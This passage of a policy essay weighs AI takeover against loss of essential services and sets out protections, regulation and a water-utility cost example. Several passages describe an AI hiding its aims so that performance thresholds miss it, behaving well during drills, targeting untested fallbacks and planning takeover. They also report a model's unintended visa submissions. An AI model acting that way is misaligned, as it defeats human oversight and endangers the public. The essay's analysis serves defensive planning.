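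Each kind of scenario can also make the other less likely. Denkenberger and colleagues expect a loss of industry to delay advanced AI significantly, because nobody could make the chips. An AI planning a takeover would therefore have a reason to prevent blackouts. In *AI 2027*, the AI expands industry until it has enough robots, and people would probably have had very reliable electricity in the years before the attack.

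A dramatic event can also cause a loss of services. In one of Denkenberger and colleagues' examples, a severe pandemic keeps so many workers at home that electricity companies can't repair small faults. The faults add up to a large blackout, and then water, phones and fuel fail too. Denkenberger and colleagues also briefly mention that people might shut down the electricity themselves to stop a rogue AI. In that case, people would be accepting the loss of services to avoid something worse.

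Because of this overlap, adding the risks together overstates the total. Suppose service loss has a 4% chance and takeover a 3% chance, including a 2% chance that both happen as parts of the same disaster. The chance of at least one is then 5%, not 7%.

### What experts expect

The largest survey described in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked about the chance of AI causing human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, but headlines in January 2024 reported the 5% answer as the chance of AI wiping out humanity. A researcher who feared something like Burton-White's ending could therefore have included it in their estimate. Critics thought the survey might have been biased towards alarm.

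Individual estimates disagree even more. Axios reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Averaging such estimates would give a figure neither of them believes.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds scenarios in which people lose control of AI only weakly plausible. It still recommends continued monitoring, partly because researchers have not tested safety techniques enough on systems that act alone for long periods or adapt their strategy. Many versions of service loss also involve a loss of control, so the finding counts against them as well as against the dramatic scenarios.

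Forecasters can also earn some trust by being right about earlier steps. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), *AI 2027* correctly predicted that coding agents would rise quickly in early 2026. That is a reason to take its forecasts of AI progress seriously, but much weaker evidence for the scenario's ending, which depends on what an AI would want and whether anyone could stop it.

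None of the experts behind these surveys and estimates were asked to choose between the two kinds of scenario. A useful survey would specify a level of harm, such as 10 million deaths by 2100, and ask how likely AI is to cause it through lost services, a direct attack, or both. Without this breakdown, a researcher's 5% estimate could refer to a virus, an army of robots or a permanent power failure.

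## Choosing protections against each kind of scenario

A protection that works well in one of these scenarios may do nothing in another. A month's supply of diesel can get a town through most blackouts, but it doesn't help people who have lost all say over services that still run perfectly. Most protections also cost money every year and look useless until something fails, so their owners need a way to tell when one has stopped working.

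### Six protections

| Protection | Where it helps most | Main cost | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested manual operation | AI mistakes, strikes, many systems failing together | Staff and practice time | Drills take longer each year, or managers postpone them |
| Several suppliers | One supplier fails, withdraws its product or has a misaligned one | A second contract, and staff who know both products | Both products fail together, or switching takes weeks |
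| Limits on what AI may control | AI mistakes, agents that exceed their instructions, strikes | Slower work and lost savings | Logs show changes outside the limits, or staff approve everything |
| Offline records and cash | Ransomware, lost bank records, payment outages | Storage, testing and idle money | A trial restoration fails, or shops refuse cash |
| Spare equipment | Physical damage, including repeated sabotage | Millions of dollars for a large transformer | The spare doesn't fit, or nobody can move it |
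| Household supplies | Any sudden stop that lasts days | A little money and cupboard space | People queue for water on the first day |

Manual operation covers the most cases because staff can take over without knowing why the AI failed. It also weakens an AI's threat to go on strike. But skills fade, so a written plan is of little use unless staff practise it.

A second supplier gives less protection than readers might infer from the table, since AI models from different companies make many of the same errors and may run in the same rented data centre. The only convincing way to test a second supplier is to switch to it for a weekend. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes that the US government designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, partly because existing rules don't adequately manage risks across the whole sector.

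Cash is probably the cheapest protection. The Dutch central bank advises people to keep €70 at home for each adult and €30 for each child. Two adults with two children would need €200 and would lose €4 a year in interest at 2%. Offline records cost more, because someone has to restore them on clean computers now and then to check that the copies work.

Household supplies help people cope with an outage for a while, but they don't restore services. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) calls for stronger civil defence against AI-enabled attacks, with roles for heads of household, farmers, companies and the armed forces. But stored food won't keep someone alive if their ventilator has no battery, so a city might save more lives by lending batteries to people who rely on such equipment than by telling everyone to stock up.

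These measures do little against the slow scenarios. Keeping trained operators preserves some human leverage, which slows gradual disempowerment a little, but people who have lost their influence need a political remedy.

### Official advice on AI in industrial control

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance from December 2025, contains the most detailed advice on limits. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies want operators to ask first whether an older, simpler technology would do the job.

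If an operator does choose AI, the agencies advise limiting the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They also advise setting performance thresholds below which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. An experienced engineer can often hear that a pump is failing while the screen still shows it as healthy.

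The advice on contracts is that operators should ask whether a product can run without the supplier's cloud, insist on being able to turn AI features off, and require suppliers to tell them about signs that the AI might give bad advice or take inappropriate action. A utility with these terms in writing would be much less exposed if a supplier went bankrupt or withdrew a model.

CISA and its partners say that all of this is voluntary. Their table of known risks covers AI that is inaccurate, hard to understand or manipulated by attackers, but not AI that pursues a goal of its own. This omission matters especially for the thresholds, because they catch a system whose results get worse, and a system hiding its aims would keep its results good.

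Someone also has to check that an AI stays within its limits. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industry is adopting AI faster than it monitors its control systems. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but an operator without it would struggle to tell whether an AI had stayed within its limits.

### A water utility decides about its pumps

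The figures in this example are illustrative. A utility supplies 200,000 people from 12 pumping stations and spends $4 million a year on electricity for the pumps. A supplier offers an AI system that would pump more when electricity is cheap, saving 12%, or $480,000. If the AI ran the pumps, the utility could also cut four operators, saving another $360,000.

If the AI fails, simple controllers start each pump when its tank runs low. If the controllers fail too, staff run the pumps by hand, which takes 20 people at a time. The utility has 44 trained people, enough for two 12-hour shifts a day and four absences. It could cut four posts, but that would leave no one to cover for illness or holidays.

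Four times a year, a manager switches off both the AI and the controllers, and crews run all 12 stations by hand for 12 hours. Full tanks could supply the taps for ten hours with no pumps running, so a shorter drill might not show whether the crews can keep the water flowing. The crews pass only if the tanks are as full at the end of the day as they were at the start. One drill a year is unannounced, and staff have to manage it with radios and paper maps.

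**The yearly cost.** At $60 an hour, the drills cost

20 × 12 × 4 × $60 = $57,600.

Radios, maps and hand-operated valves bring the total to about $100,000. Keeping the four operators also means giving up $360,000 in savings, so the fallback costs about $460,000 a year.

| Arrangement | Electricity saved | Wages saved | Drills and upkeep | Net saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs the pumps, no fallback | $480,000 | $360,000 | None | $840,000 |
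| AI runs the pumps, with the fallback | $480,000 | None | $100,000 | $380,000 |
| AI proposes a daily schedule and an operator loads it, with the fallback | $400,000 | None | $100,000 | $300,000 |

The daily schedule looks like the best choice, at least for the first few years. It gives up only $80,000 a year compared with letting the AI run the pumps, and the AI is never connected to them. This fits the agencies' preference for sending data out of a control network without leaving a permanent way in. An operator can also check the schedule carefully, because there is only one each morning.

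The clearest sign that the utility depends too much on the AI would be a manager cancelling the drill because switching off the AI seems too dangerous. Slower drills would also be a warning. At first, crews take over all 12 stations within three hours. If that rises to five, the utility should give the AI no further work until staff have practised more. At ten hours, the tanks would be empty before crews had taken over. Another warning would be having fewer than 40 trained people, because the utility could no longer fill both shifts.

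Many utilities couldn't copy this plan. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* points out that infrastructure operators range from major firms to one-person local water authorities. A very small utility could share a trained crew with its neighbours, but if they all used the same AI product and it failed at every utility on the same day, the crew couldn't be everywhere at once.

### Why the utility might drop the fallback anyway

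A utility saves money by going without a fallback, but the public bears most of the harm from an outage. Suppose that without a fallback, there is a 2% chance each year that the AI fails and leaves the town's 200,000 people without water for three days. If each day without water costs each person $100, the outage does $60 million of harm, or $1.2 million a year on average. The utility loses perhaps $5 million of that kind of outage in repairs, fines and unsold water, which averages $100,000 a year.

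From the utility's side, then, the fallback costs $460,000 a year and prevents $100,000 in losses. A manager who cares only about the budget will drop it, although the town would be far better off with it. The utility would have a financial reason to keep it only if each such outage cost the utility at least

$460,000 ÷ 0.02 = $23 million.

A regulator could raise the utility's losses through fines or compensation, but a small utility might go bankrupt before it paid. It is probably simpler to require the drills and let the utility add the cost, $2.30 per person per year, to its bills. With spare equipment, each company can also hope that a neighbour will buy the expensive transformer and lend it out.

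### What governments require, and what is still voluntary

Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, urge US federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies to apply established practice from earlier risky technologies to AI in critical infrastructure. They stress that protections should go in now, while the investment boom can pay for them and before AI becomes so embedded that reversing course is prohibitively expensive. Acting early makes sense for the water utility, which can afford to keep its 44 trained people but could need years to find and train replacements if they left.

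PCAST, the US president's science advisers, recommended setting "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. For water, that might mean a number of litres per person per day. Every drill could then be judged against that minimum. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, including stronger basic cybersecurity and more use of AI by defenders. The coalition represents companies that sell industrial security, so it would gain from both.

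US rules focus mostly on incidents at AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions that included a model submitting 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a process for this. California's reporting law already applies, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would set a 72-hour deadline.

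The European Union has gone further, though it has postponed the part that matters most to utilities.

| Measure | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| Code of practice for those models | Detailed steps and deadlines | Voluntary |
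| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | Testing, record-keeping and human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Essential operators report disruptions within 24 hours | In force, with duties starting after states designate operators |

The duties for general-purpose models cover systems that can do many kinds of task. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The EU's AI Office was due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, and ComplexDiscovery reports that the summer's amendments did not change that date.

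The code gives developers one way to comply. Under its text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they should consider whether a model has access to critical infrastructure and whether the harm could cascade or be hard to reverse. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

Under the code, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Read literally, "irreversible" would exclude an outage like the Iberian blackout, even if an AI model had caused it, because the power came back within a day. The developer would still have to report serious harm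 to people's health, but could take up to 15 days.

The high-risk duties apply to specific products, such as AI that helps to run a water supply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them for uses that include critical infrastructure, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that suppliers who lawfully sell at least one unit of a model before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until they significantly change its design. Suppliers might therefore put off improvements to keep the exemption, and utilities could be running AI outside these rules for years.

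Even after 2027, a regulator might not learn that AI had caused an outage. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes a proposal under which infrastructure companies would report most incidents under their own sector's rules, and use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights. This would spare a utility from filing the same report twice during an emergency. But outages caused by AI may go uncounted if, for example, the water regulator records only burst mains and the AI regulator records only rights violations.

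### Kasirzadeh's two kinds of oversight

Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight for advanced AI, where the danger is one decisive event, and distributed monitoring for harms that accumulate. Central oversight suits advanced AI because few companies can build it, so one well-staffed authority could inspect them all. Accumulating harms appear in many places at once, and the people best placed to notice them work in hospitals, banks, utilities and local government.

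Suppose a health regulator finds that a third of hospitals can no longer work with paper records, a telecoms regulator finds that phone masts now have less backup battery power, and a water regulator finds that emergency drills are taking longer. Each may decide that its own problem isn't urgent. Only someone who reads all three reports would see that a long power cut had become much more dangerous. Kasirzadeh suggests basing thresholds for action on estimates of likelihood and impact, past trends and the views of a wide range of experts, and updating the thresholds regularly.

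The monitoring would be fairly cheap, since much of it would use existing inspections. Giving someone the authority to act on the combined findings would be harder. The system would have failed if an outage took everyone by surprise and an inquiry later found all the warnings in separate files.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) similarly argue for independent reporting that covers more than the leading AI companies. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. An authority that inspected only the leading companies wouldn't detect such a worm until it reached someone's network.

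### Whether resilience is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes can kill people, argue in the same essay that governments should put resilience ahead of restricting the technology. Resilience means being able to limit harm, recover and adapt, and it is useful even if forecasts about AI are wrong. They think restrictions on who can build powerful AI would be hard to enforce, because training a model of a given capability keeps getting cheaper. Restrictions would also give up benefits, including AI that defenders could use, and leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone.

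The case for protections that work regardless of the cause is strong for most of the outages in the record. Supermarkets with protected refrigeration controllers would have kept their food cold whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or an AI. Similarly, a tested fallback for pumps works the same way whatever made them stop.

Unlike an accident, a capable AI system could deliberately target weak points. Suppose fallbacks have stopped working, unnoticed, at 5 of a country's 100 water utilities (an invented figure). A random fault at one utility has a 5% chance of hitting one of those five, but an AI system that had read the maintenance records could choose them every time. It could also wait for a cold week when diesel was short, or behave perfectly through every drill. If a utility had used the same AI to plan its drills, the system would already have information about what staff had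 never tested.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this assumes people will let such a system gain so much power and access unchecked, which they doubt. So the disagreement is mostly about what AI will be like, and much less about whether utilities should keep trained operators. Resilience would still hinder a hostile system, but it probably couldn't stop one that kept undoing repairs. Stopping such a system requires limits on what AI systems can reach and on which systems companies build and deploy.

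Some proposals combine the two. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues treat resilience as one of seven areas, along with transparency and technology for verifying international agreements. If automated AI research became too dangerous, they propose that companies move resources from the riskiest work into safety research and resilience. They also want every measure to be cheap, or clearly useful, even if the danger never arrives. The water utility's fallback qualifies at $2.30 per person per year, because it would also protect the town from a faulty update or a criminal. However, the utility cannot control which systems AI companies train.
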